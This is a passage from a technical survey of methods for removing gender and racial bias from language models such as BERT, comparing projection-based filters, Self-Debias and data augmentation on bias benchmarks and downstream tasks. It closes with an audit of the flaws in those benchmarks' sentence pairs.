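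Most of the improvement comes from two of the six tests, and one test got much worse. When Liang and colleagues estimated the direction from simple templates instead of real sentences, the mean was 0.298, so the real sentences account for a little less than half of the improvement. The baseline is also uncertain, because Meade and colleagues got a mean of 0.620 for unmodified BERT-base, and the gap between the two baselines is more than twice the improvement.

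Removing the gender direction doesn't bring every score to zero, partly because the estimated direction may differ from the one that separates SEAT's word lists. Another reason is that the effect size can stay large even when a filter shrinks all the associations.

Liang and colleagues also had to filter every sentence, because they had no reliable way to pick out the neutral ones. The filter therefore removes the gender component from "She gave birth to me" as well as from "I am a doctor". Classifiers trained on the filtered vectors scored somewhat lower, falling from 92.7 to 89.1 on the sentiment of film reviews and from 57.6 to 55.4 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Because fine-tuning changes the vectors, Liang and colleagues had to estimate the direction again for each fine-tuned model.

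### What a projection leaves behind

The main objection to this family of methods predates SentenceDebias. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two sets of debiased static embeddings. One was produced by Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection, and the other, GN-GloVe, by a training procedure designed to confine gender information to a single coordinate, which users can then drop.

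Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words according to the original vectors, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then grouped the debiased vectors into two clusters without using any gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words with the projected vectors and 85.6% with the GN-GloVe vectors. They also trained a classifier with a curved decision boundary on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original bias of 88.9% of the words from the projected vectors, down from 98.3% before debiasing, and 96.5% from the GN-GloVe vectors.

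The projection makes "nurse" equally distant from "he" and "she", but it hardly changes the distance from "nurse" to "receptionist" or "caregiver". Words that share a stereotype stay close together. Gonen and Goldberg argue that this remaining similarity is the more dangerous part of the bias, because a system that screens résumés could learn to favor men from such words without using a pronoun.

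The words "nurse" and "caregiver" may cluster for reasons other than gender. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about "chemist", which will have male-biased neighbors as long as it is close to other scientific words. So the clusters don't prove that the vectors still encode gender as such. But a classifier can use them as a substitute for gender either way, so the original criticism still holds.

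### Projecting repeatedly

Ravfogel and colleagues' response was to stop choosing the direction by hand. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights $w$, and its nullspace is the set of vectors for which that sum is zero. INLP projects every vector into the nullspace:

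$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

After this projection, that classifier can no longer predict gender, but a newly trained one often can. INLP therefore trains another classifier on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats until a new classifier is no more accurate than always predicting the more common label.

On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions left accuracy at 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions taken from pairs like "she" and "he". The gender clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also disappeared almost completely.

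Other parts of the objection still held. A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of biased words among its neighbors only fell from 0.852 to 0.734. A classifier of the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used dropped to chance, which shows that relying on any single non-linear test can be misleading.

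### Why one direction can be enough

INLP removes many directions, and some of the information it deletes has nothing to do with gender. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection along the line between the male and female averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less. However, INLP gave better scores on the word association test.

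An invented example shows why the number of directions can differ so much. There are equal numbers of male and female vectors, with averages of (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each gender, the coordinates vary independently, with a variance of 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The best linear classifier gives the first coordinate four times the weight of the second because the first varies less, so INLP starts by removing the direction (4, 1).

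| Filter | Male average | Female average | Mean squared change to the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| INLP, one round | (−0.18, 0.71) | (0.18, −0.71) | 2.6 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 7.0 |
| Projection along the line between averages | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4.5 |
| LEACE | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 3.6 |

After one round of INLP, the average vectors for each gender still differ, so a second classifier can still predict gender. The second round prevents this by removing the only remaining direction, but that makes every vector zero. The direction that best predicts gender is not necessarily the best one to remove.

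Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched for the best direction to remove with a method called RLACE. It alternates between training a classifier to predict gender and adjusting the projection to make those predictions as bad as possible, until neither step brings much improvement. The table gives results for biographies, using vectors from BERT without fine-tuning. The last column is the root mean square, over professions, of the gap in true positive rates.

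| Filter | Accuracy at predicting gender | Accuracy at predicting profession | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy, so RLACE needed one direction to do what took INLP about 100. Using the principal component approach to remove up to ten directions from GloVe vectors had almost no effect on how well a linear classifier predicted gender. This casts doubt on SentenceDebias, which finds its directions in the same way, though the two experiments used different kinds of vectors.

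### What LEACE guarantees

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) replaced the search that RLACE requires with a formula. They proved that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a group label from a set of vectors if and only if every group has the same average vector.

One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's score for a group's average vector equals its average score over the group. For the convex loss functions normally used in training, the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at that average score. If all groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, so the classifier's total loss can't be lower than if it made a constant guess by giving every example that score.

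Many filters equalise the averages. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. For two groups, with $\delta$ the difference between their averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix (which records how the coordinates vary together), it reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{+} (x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{+}\,\delta}\;\delta$$

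where $\Sigma^{+}$ is the inverse of $\Sigma$, or the nearest equivalent if it has none. The filter slides each vector along the line between the two averages, and the fraction determines how far. In the example above, it subtracts $(4x_1 + x_2)/5$ from both coordinates. The male average (1, 1) moves by exactly 1 and lands on (0, 0).

After LEACE filtered BERT's biography vectors, a linear classifier could predict gender from them no better than chance. LEACE also ran about 100 times faster than RLACE. The profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and its gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the filtered vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement.

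### How a gap survives the guarantee

The refitted classifier was linear, so the guarantee covered it. The gap could return because the guarantee applies to the whole population, while the gap compares women and men within one profession. Another invented example has 100 women and 100 men, with a single coordinate left after filtering:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 people at 4 | 20 people at −6 | 2 |
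| Men | 20 people at 10 | 80 people at 0 | 2 |

The averages for women and men are equal, as LEACE requires. A profession classifier would put its cutoff at 2, with nurses above and surgeons below. But female nurses are only 2 above the cutoff, while male nurses are 8 above it. If individuals vary randomly around these positions, the classifier would misclassify a larger share of female nurses than of male nurses.

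In the theorem, "no better than a constant guess" refers to the loss, and a classifier's accuracy can still be better than that of a constant guess. In the example, guessing "woman" for everyone above 2 would be right for 160 of the 200 people. Logistic regression wouldn't find this rule, because its loss penalises large errors heavily, and the 40 people the rule gets wrong are four times as far from the cutoff as the 160 it gets right.

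*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) separates these two requirements. It calls the first global and imposes the second within each group of the task. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed the problem in 2020. In their experiments, they trained each INLP classifier on biographies of people from one randomly chosen profession. With 300 classifiers, the gap for BERT fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

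### Recovery by non-linear classifiers

Linear erasure only partly answers Gonen and Goldberg's criticism, because it can leave non-linear patterns that reveal gender. Suppose the women in a dataset have the values −1 and 1 on some coordinate, and the men have −3 and 3. Both averages are zero, so LEACE would change nothing, but squaring the values separates the groups perfectly. Real vectors seem to contain such patterns. After RLACE reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy on GloVe vectors, two non-linear classifiers still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy.

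*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to close this gap by training a neural network to predict gender and using its gradients to decide how to move each vector. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested filters that also remove quadratic patterns, such as the one in the example. These filters backfired, and the paper urges caution with them but found LEACE reliable. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no filter can stop every non-linear classifier without ruining the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

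Whether the non-linear patterns left by a linear filter matter depends on the model that uses the filtered vectors. A single linear layer directly on top of the filter, as in a simple occupation classifier, can't exploit these patterns, and Ravfogel and colleagues recommend using linear filters only in this way. A classifier with a hidden layer can recover them. Fine-tuning the encoder underneath the filter is also risky because the filter was fitted to the vectors the encoder produced before fine-tuning.

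Erasing gender after fine-tuning avoids that last problem, but it barely improved fairness in the RLACE experiments. For a BERT already fine-tuned on the biographies, removing one direction lowered gender prediction accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6%, while the gap between men and women only fell from 0.123 to 0.117. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.011.

### How BERT spreads gender across its dimensions

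In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on 508 books and tracked how it came to encode gender. They trained linear classifiers on the model's 768-dimensional vectors to tell male words from female ones, such as the Dutch for "king" and "queen". With all 768 dimensions, accuracy was about 92%. A classifier using only the best single dimension reached about 77%, but removing that dimension from the full vectors left accuracy at about 92%.

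Deleting one dimension would therefore be a poor way to debias this model, but removing one direction might still work. A dimension is one of the 768 numbers, while a direction can combine all of them, and the classifier that reached 92% used a single direction. Klein and colleagues see their result as support for the INLP paper's claim that gender occupies many directions. The RLACE and LEACE results count against that claim for linear classifiers. The Dutch study does suggest that a direction has to be estimated from plenty of data, since the signal is spread thinly across the dimensions.

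In the second half of the study, which matters more for debiasing, Klein and colleagues put occupations into sentences like "She is a plumber" and checked which side of the gender direction the occupation's vector fell on. Many Dutch occupation names have a female form with its own ending. The table covers only the unmarked forms, which people use for both sexes, and shows the reported accuracies converted to the share of vectors on the female side.

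| Occupation | Sentence about a man | Sentence about a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Held mostly by women | 60% | 60% |
| Held mostly by men | 7% | 9% |

The occupation's stereotype made a large difference, but whether the sentence was about a man or a woman made almost none. So a direction learned from words like "king" and "queen" also sorts occupations by stereotype, which projection methods depend on. However, Klein and colleagues did not test any debiasing method, and their training text had only about 26 million words, compared with 3.3 billion for the original BERT. A model trained on more data might make better use of the pronoun.

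### Self-Debias: filtering the word probabilities

*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) introduces Self-Debias, a method that corrects the model's predictions without changing its representations. It runs the model twice, first on the ordinary input $x$ and then on $x$ preceded by a sentence that invites bias, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender". The method treats words that become more probable in the second run as suspect and scales down their probabilities from the first.

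For each word $w$, the method computes the difference between the two probabilities:

$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{prefix} + x)$$

The new probability is proportional to $\alpha(w)\,p(w \mid x)$, where

$$\alpha(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta(w) \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta(w)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.10 without the prefix and 0.14 with it, and $\lambda$ is 50. The difference is −0.04, so the factor is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, and the word's probability drops to 0.0135. If no other word's probability is reduced, rescaling the probabilities to add up to one raises it to about 0.015. In the experiments, Schick and colleagues didn't let the factor fall below 0.01.

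The formula uses the difference between the probabilities, not their ratio, so it mostly affects common words. A rare word whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.004 has become four times as likely, which is a much stronger sign of bias than a rise from 0.10 to 0.14. But the rare word's factor is $e^{-0.15}$, or 0.86, so it keeps most of its probability.

On CrowS-Pairs, with a prefix for each type of bias and $\lambda$ = 50, the overall stereotype score fell from 60.5 to 56.8 for BERT-base and from 65.5 to 58.8 for RoBERTa-large. BERT-base's gender score improved from 58.0 to 51.9, but its sexual orientation score worsened from 67.9 to 77.4, a change of eight pairs out of 84. Schick and colleagues suggest that the prefix fails when both sentences in a pair are hostile, as with "You can't trust gay guys at all" and the same sentence about straight guys. RoBERTa's pseudo-perplexity rose from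 8.6 to about 9.7. With a weaker setting of $\lambda$ = 10, it rose only to 8.8, but the stereotype score fell only to 61.7.

The method assumes that the model can recognise discrimination when a prefix mentions it. Schick and colleagues tested a related ability by asking models whether a text was, for example, toxic or threatening. The largest model they tried, with 11 billion parameters, was right 87.3% of the time, but the smallest, a GPT-2 with 117 million, did no better than chance. BERT-base is about the same size as that GPT-2, so the prefix may shift its predictions for some other reason. Repeating the test with an irrelevant prefix of the same length would help to settle this.

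Self-Debias acts after the model has computed its representations, and it leaves the weights and the vector for any given sentence unchanged. The second run produces different vectors, but the method uses them only to get the second set of probabilities. SEAT compares sentence vectors, so its score would be identical before and after, which is why Meade and colleagues leave Self-Debias out of their SEAT results. Self-Debias doesn't help an occupation classifier either, because the classifier uses the same unchanged vectors.

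## Do debiased models score better on every test, and at what cost?

A debiased model usually does better on some bias tests and worse on others, and the pattern changes with the model and the type of bias. Meade and colleagues made the comparison that later researchers still build on. They applied CDA, increased dropout, INLP, SentenceDebias and Self-Debias to BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 (an early left-to-right text generator), then tested the debiased models with SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

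### Five methods on three tests

The table covers gender bias in BERT-base. The first row gives the original model's scores, and the other rows show how much each method changed them. In every column, a minus sign means an improvement.

| Method | SEAT (mean absolute effect size) | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 |
| CDA | +0.102 | −0.67 | −1.14 |
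| Dropout | +0.144 | +0.38 | −1.91 |
| INLP | −0.416 | −3.03 | −6.10 |
| SentenceDebias | −0.186 | −0.91 | −4.96 |
| Self-Debias | does not apply | −0.94 | −4.96 |

INLP improved all three scores the most, and SentenceDebias also improved all three. CDA and dropout improved the CrowS-Pairs score but made the SEAT average worse. Meade and colleagues attribute this to the fact that INLP and SentenceDebias are designed to remove all gender information from the representations, which SEAT compares. CDA only evens out the words on its swap list. Its largest SEAT increase, from 0.937 to 1.342, was on the test that links math and arts with first names, and the list contains no first names.

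Some of these changes involve very few examples. CrowS-Pairs has 262 gender pairs, so CDA's change of 1.14 points corresponds to three pairs and INLP's 6.10 points to 16. A later section discusses whether such differences exceed noise.

The other models gave less consistent results. Self-Debias can't affect SEAT, so 16 model-method combinations have gender scores on all three tests. Only five improved on all three: BERT with INLP or SentenceDebias, and RoBERTa with CDA, INLP or SentenceDebias. ALBERT started at 48.09 on CrowS-Pairs, which is slightly anti-stereotypical, and both projection methods pushed it further from 50. With GPT-2, all four methods raised the SEAT average. But the original GPT-2 averaged only 0.113 and had no significant result on any of the six SEAT tests, so there was little measured bias to remove. Meade and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt SEAT rather than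 as evidence that GPT-2 was unbiased.

Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method overall. Across four models and three types of bias, it improved 22 of 24 scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the best record of the five methods. The two exceptions were ALBERT's gender scores, which worsened from 59.93 to 61.52 on StereoSet and from 48.09 to 45.04 on CrowS-Pairs. Yet they describe the CrowS-Pairs improvements as consistent across all four models. Both tests, though, compare word probabilities, which Self-Debias adjusts.

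### A different winner for race

For racial bias in the same model, the order of the methods is almost reversed:

| Method | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.620 | 57.03 | 62.33 |
| CDA | 0.569 | 56.73 | 56.70 |
| Dropout | 0.554 | 57.07 | 59.03 |
| INLP | 0.639 | 57.29 | 67.96 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.612 | 57.78 | 62.72 |
| Self-Debias | does not apply | 54.30 | 56.70 |

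For race, INLP, the best method for gender, made all three scores worse. On CrowS-Pairs, the model scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 29 more pairs out of 516. CDA, which had looked weak, improved all three scores. For religion, CDA and dropout improved every score, while INLP made StereoSet worse and SentenceDebias made CrowS-Pairs worse.

INLP's training data may partly explain why it did little to reduce racial bias, but not why it made the CrowS-Pairs score so much worse. Its classifiers learned from Wikipedia sentences that Meade and colleagues had sorted by words such as "black", "asian", "africa" and "china". A classifier can separate many of those sentences by topic, such as which continent they are about, and removing that information needn't affect stereotypes about people.

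### The cost in language modeling

Damage to a model can also lower its stereotype score, so Meade and colleagues checked for such damage by computing pseudo-perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia articles and StereoSet's language modeling score. They did not report ICAT, StereoSet's combined score, so the last column below applies its formula to their figures for gender-debiased BERT.

| Method | Pseudo-perplexity | Language modeling score | ICAT |
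|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.469 | 84.17 | 66.9 |
| CDA | 4.096 | 83.08 | 67.1 |
| Dropout | 4.202 | 83.04 | 65.3 |
| INLP | 6.152 | 80.63 | 68.9 |
| SentenceDebias | 4.483 | 84.20 | 68.4 |
| Self-Debias | 5.494 | 84.09 | 68.4 |

These ICAT values combine stereotype scores from the gender items with language modeling scores from the full test set. They are good enough for comparing the rows with each other.

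INLP has the highest ICAT in the table and the worst language modeling on both measures. Its pseudo-perplexity of 6.152 means that the geometric mean of the probability BERT assigns to the correct hidden word fell from about 22% to 16%. ICAT still rises because a three-point improvement in stereotype score outweighs a loss of three and a half points in language modeling score. The damage isn't surprising, since Meade and colleagues trained 80 classifiers for INLP, and each one removes at least one direction from a space of 768. A useful control would be to remove the same number of random directions and see how far the stereotype scores fall.

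SentenceDebias lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score by almost five points with practically no change in either language measure. This is the best evidence that bias scores can improve without damage to the model's language ability.

For the other methods, the two measures give conflicting results. Self-Debias lowered the language modeling score by only 0.08 points, and Meade and colleagues describe its effect on language modeling as minimal, but it raised pseudo-perplexity by 23%. StereoSet's language modeling test is too easy to reveal this kind of damage. CDA and dropout improved pseudo-perplexity but slightly lowered the language modeling score. Meade and colleagues suspect that pseudo-perplexity improved because both methods involved extra training on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the pseudo-perplexity test text.

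The trade-off was much worse in some other models. CDA lowered ALBERT's gender score on StereoSet from 59.93 to 55.85, one of the larger improvements in the survey, but its language modeling score fell from 89.77 to 77.11. ICAT reflected this loss, falling from 71.9 to 68.1. It did not reflect the damage SentenceDebias did to GPT-2. The model's perplexity more than doubled, from 30.2 to 65.5, while its ICAT score rose from 68.0 to 76.9.

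### The cost in accuracy on other tasks

Developers who use BERT as an encoder may not care how well it fills in blanks. Meade and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the gender-debiased models on GLUE, a standard set of nine language tasks that includes judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence implies another. The scores are means over three training runs. The right-hand column leaves out WNLI, a task that has only 71 test items and involves working out what pronouns refer to.

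| BERT | Average of nine tasks | Average without WNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.74 | 82.0 |
| CDA | 77.52 | 82.5 |
| Dropout | 76.28 | 81.2 |
| INLP | 76.76 | 82.2 |
| SentenceDebias | 77.81 | 82.0 |

INLP lowered the average score by a point, entirely because accuracy on WNLI fell from 43.66% to 32.86%. The original model was already below chance on that task. On the other eight tasks, the INLP model was slightly better than the original.

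The loss from dropout is more convincing. About half of it also comes from WNLI, but nearly all the rest comes from the grammar task, where BERT's score fell from 55.89 to 49.83. ALBERT's score there fell further, from 55.51 to 12.37. With those exceptions, debiasing had little effect on GLUE. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever it needs for the task. If so, fine-tuning might also restore the bias.

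### Losses that an average hides

GLUE's designers didn't choose its items with gender in mind, so a debiasing method could damage a model's handling of sentences about women while hardly changing the average score. In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki looked for such damage. They applied CDA, dropout or the orthogonality loss while fine-tuning BERT-base on the nine tasks. They then calculated separate scores for test items containing female words, male words or occupation names. In the film review task, for example, 187 of the 872 items contained a female word and 75 contained an occupation.

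Averaging their published figures over the nine tasks gives these changes from the original model, in points:

| Method | All items | Items with female words | Items with occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | −1.03 | −1.64 | −1.09 |
| Dropout | −0.33 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Orthogonality loss | −0.30 | −0.63 | −0.52 |

Items with female words did worse than the full set in all 27 combinations of task and method. The largest gap was on the grammar task, where CDA lowered the score by 1.36 points overall and by 3.42 on items with female words. In several other cases, scores rose slightly on the full set but fell slightly on items with female words. With the orthogonality loss, for instance, accuracy on film reviews rose by 0.22 points overall but fell by 0.15 on reviews with female words.

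A second experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. The researchers swapped the gendered pronouns in 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%, then fine-tuned BERT on the three largest tasks. The loss on items with female, male or occupational words grew with the share of swapped examples, but on the full sets of two of the tasks it went up and down. Part of the loss may come from swaps that produce nonsense, such as "He gets pregnant", which teach the model to ignore something true.

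The way the study sorted the items has problems, though. The subset with male words makes up 69% to 100% of each task, including 98% of a task based on Wikipedia sentences, which is too many for all of them to be about men. The search may have counted letters inside other words, such as the "he" in "the", and the female subset could contain similar errors. Some subsets are also too small to use. Only six WNLI items contain an occupation, so one changed answer in a single run would move the score by almost 17 points, and the reported loss of 2.71 points means very little.

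I still trust the direction of the result for female words because it is consistent. The losses are mostly below two points, which many developers would accept, but they affect the people the method was supposed to help.

### A newer comparison with seven models

Drechsel and Herbold tested GRADIEND, their gradient-based editing method, against seven others. They used BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT (a compressed BERT), RoBERTa-large, GPT-2 and two 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 text generators. They kept StereoSet and SEAT as bias tests and dropped CrowS-Pairs because of published criticism of it.

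Drechsel and Herbold also gave every score a 95% interval by bootstrapping, or recomputing the score on 1,000 random resamples of the model's results. They called an improvement significant only if the intervals before and after debiasing didn't overlap. For BERT-base, the original StereoSet gender score was 61.24 ± 1.89, an interval wider than most of the changes in the earlier survey. They conclude that the older methods look less clearly effective given such intervals.

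To summarize the results for seven models, they ranked the versions of each model by bias and rescaled the ranks from 0 (most biased) to 1 (least biased). They then averaged the rescaled ranks over the models and the two tests. Some of the gender results are below, with the average change in language modeling score and GLUE. An asterisk marks methods they did not run on the Llama models.

| Version | Mean rank | StereoSet rank | SEAT rank | Language modeling score | GLUE |
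|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND + INLP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| CDA + INLP* | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | +0.97 | +0.36 |
| Dropout + INLP* | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.64 | −1.09 | −2.43 |
| INLP | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| GRADIEND + SentenceDebias | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.61 | −1.12 | −0.92 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.72 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| GRADIEND | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.73 | 0.00 |
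| CDA* | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.45 | +0.23 | +0.45 |
| Self-Debias | 0.41 | 0.41 | does not apply | −9.65 | does not apply |
| LEACE | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.41 | −0.49 | +0.01 |
| RLACE | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.40 | −2.19 | −0.06 |
| Dropout* | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −2.11 | −3.09 |
| Original | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

The top four methods all include INLP. Drechsel and Herbold write that GRADIEND with SentenceDebias came second, but their ranks put it fifth, behind INLP alone. Combining methods seems to help. GRADIEND alone lowered GPT-2's StereoSet score by 3.54 points, INLP alone lowered it by 2.27, and the two together lowered it by 5.27. For RoBERTa, the reductions were 2.90 with GRADIEND, 4.09 with INLP, and 6.29 with both. Since the effects nearly add up, the two methods probably change partly different things.

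LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can find gender in the vectors it was fitted to, yet it ranks far below INLP on the bias tests. Evidently, removing gender information doesn't ensure a good score. INLP removes many more directions, and some of the extra ones may affect the scores even though hiding gender doesn't require removing them.

INLP also appears to do almost no harm in the newer comparison, whereas it lowered BERT's language modeling score by 3.54 points in the earlier survey. The two studies used different checkpoints. For example, the newer one used a version of BERT-base that distinguishes capital letters. It also left out pseudo-perplexity, the measure on which INLP had done worst.

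RLACE lowered GPT-2's StereoSet score from 62.63 to 53.54, by far the best result for that model. But it also lowered the language modeling score from 91.02 to 75.66, a severe drop that RLACE's average doesn't show. ICAT, calculated as before, still rose from 68.0 to 70.3.

For race and religion, Drechsel and Herbold found no significant SEAT improvement from any method. They write that for race the original models outperformed all the debiasing methods on average, but this doesn't match their ranks, which put the original models (mean rank 0.44) below five of the debiased versions. The statement is closer to true for SEAT alone, where the original models tie with INLP for first. A version of GRADIEND trained on terms for Asian and white people did better than the original models on StereoSet (0.79 against 0.24) but worse on SEAT, and its language modeling score fell by 5.45 points.

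### The puzzle of Self-Debias

Self-Debias ranks first for both race and religion, but only on StereoSet. In the earlier survey, it never lowered a model's language modeling score by more than two points, but in Drechsel and Herbold's comparison, the average loss is 9.65 points for gender, 9.60 for religion, and only 1.24 for race.

The cause is unclear. GPT-2 lost 1.94 points for gender in the first study and 2.48 in the second, so it can't account for the difference. The other six models must have lost about 10.8 points each on average. If the four BERT-style models lost as little as before, the two Llama models, which the earlier survey didn't include, must have lost more than 30 points each on average. Such a loss could come from how the method was adapted to the Llama models or from a real weakness of the method. The small loss for race suggests that the wording of the prefix matters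 too. Until these possibilities are tested separately, the average loss of 9.65 points is weak evidence about what Self-Debias does to BERT.

### Models biased on purpose

Drechsel and Herbold also used GRADIEND to make models that strongly favor one gender. They measured the effect by having the models predict the missing name in 500 sentences, such as one about a friend who loves taking care of babies. The original BERT-base gave women's names a total probability of 0.41 and men's names 0.54. The female-biased version gave them 0.95 and 0.03, and the male-biased version did the reverse.

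Both kinds of model nevertheless rank as less biased than the originals, with mean ranks of 0.36 and 0.32 against 0.17. On StereoSet, the female-biased models rank slightly above the neutral ones (0.51 against 0.50). BERT-base scored 61.24 on this test in its original version, 60.49 in its neutral version and 58.95 in its female-biased version.

The design of the tests helps explain this. SEAT subtracts the association of one set of words from that of another, so a shift towards women that affects both sets equally cancels out. In many StereoSet items, the group is given and the model chooses a trait, and a general preference for women's names doesn't favor "soft" over "determined". Both tests measure links between gender and particular traits or roles, and those links can be weak in a model that predicts a woman's name almost every time. Such a model would still be a poor choice for any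 application that has to treat women and men alike.

### Better outputs, similar representations

The bias tests so far mostly measure a model's predictions or the distances between its vectors. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, tested whether debiasing also makes gender harder to extract from the representations. They debiased BERT and RoBERTa with CDA, increased dropout, the orthogonality loss, and ADELE, which trains small adapters on swapped text. They then trained probes on each layer to predict the gender of the person in an online biography. They measured compression, which is higher when a probe can extract gender more easily.

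To test the outputs, they used CrowS-Pairs, ICAT and the gender neutrality score of a test called DiFair, for which 100 is ideal. Of the 12 debiased models, 11 improved on at least two of the three, and six of those improved on all three. RoBERTa with ADELE improved only on CrowS-Pairs, although they write that every debiased model improved on at least two. Scores could also differ sharply between tests. BERT-large pretrained with raised dropout had the best neutrality score in the study, 91.09, and the worst ICAT, 54.95.

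The probes gave a less favorable picture:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | ICAT | DiFair | Compression of gender, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, original | 55.34 | 63.99 | 58.70 | 23.08 |
| BERT-large, CDA during pretraining | 53.82 | 70.59 | 84.26 | 11.98 |
| BERT-large, CDA after pretraining | 56.87 | 69.14 | 84.56 | 20.34 |
| BERT-base, original | 58.02 | 62.02 | 63.91 | 23.47 |
| BERT-base, dropout after pretraining | 57.25 | 66.45 | 68.59 | 24.63 |

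The two CDA versions of BERT-large have nearly the same ICAT and DiFair scores, but their internal representations differ a lot. CDA during pretraining roughly halved the compression, while CDA after pretraining reduced it by only 12%. Dropout improved all three output scores of BERT-base but made gender slightly easier to extract. Debiasing can evidently make a model's predictions more even without removing the gender information that had skewed them.

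The probe can still predict gender easily when compression is halved. At a compression of 23.08, it needed about 0.043 bits per label, which corresponds to an average probability of 97% for the correct gender. At 11.98, that probability is 94%.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define a model as biased if a probe can extract gender from it much more easily than from an untrained network. That is arguably the wrong standard for CDA, which is meant to stop a model from linking "he" and "she" to occupations, not from telling them apart. High compression after CDA therefore doesn't prove that the stereotypes survived. The only version that came close to a substantial reduction required pretraining BERT-large again from scratch.

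## Do the tests measure social bias?

StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT often give conflicting results for the same debiased model. Each test may measure a different part of social bias, or the scores may depend partly on other things, such as how common the words are, badly written items and the choice of template. Researchers have checked this by reading the test items one by one and by altering them to see whether the scores change as they should.

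### An audit of the sentence pairs

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, and two tests in which a system works out whom a pronoun refers to, WinoBias and Winogender. The researchers looked for signs that each test had a clear definition of a stereotype and that its items matched that definition, rather than imposing a definition of their own.

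Four of the researchers read items independently and merged their notes into a list of faults. They then labelled a random sample of 100 items from each dataset except Winogender, for which they labelled all 120 templates.

| Test | Items with no listed fault | Items with no fault or only basic errors |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, fill-in items | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, next-sentence items | 0% | 9% |
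| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable from syntax | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Basic errors include typos, bad grammar and pairs that differ in more than one respect. Correcting all of them would still leave 93% of CrowS-Pairs with a deeper fault. The main faults in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs include:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
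| No harmful stereotype | A civil servant is a bureaucrat, or a bee keeper, at heart |
| No unequal power between the groups | A man bets on a Scottish, or an American, horse |
| A true statement | Most people in Afghanistan are Muslim |
| Both versions are stereotypes | Asian, or Indian, fathers are dictators in their families |
| Groups of different kinds | Two lawyers, or two black people, do the hard work |
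| A name stands in for a group | Julius, or Tom, is the first prisoner to see his new cell |
| One version makes no sense | Vince was poor, or rich, so he had very little money |
| One word fits far better for other reasons | A construction worker's wheelbarrow, or wheelchair, gets stuck in gravel |

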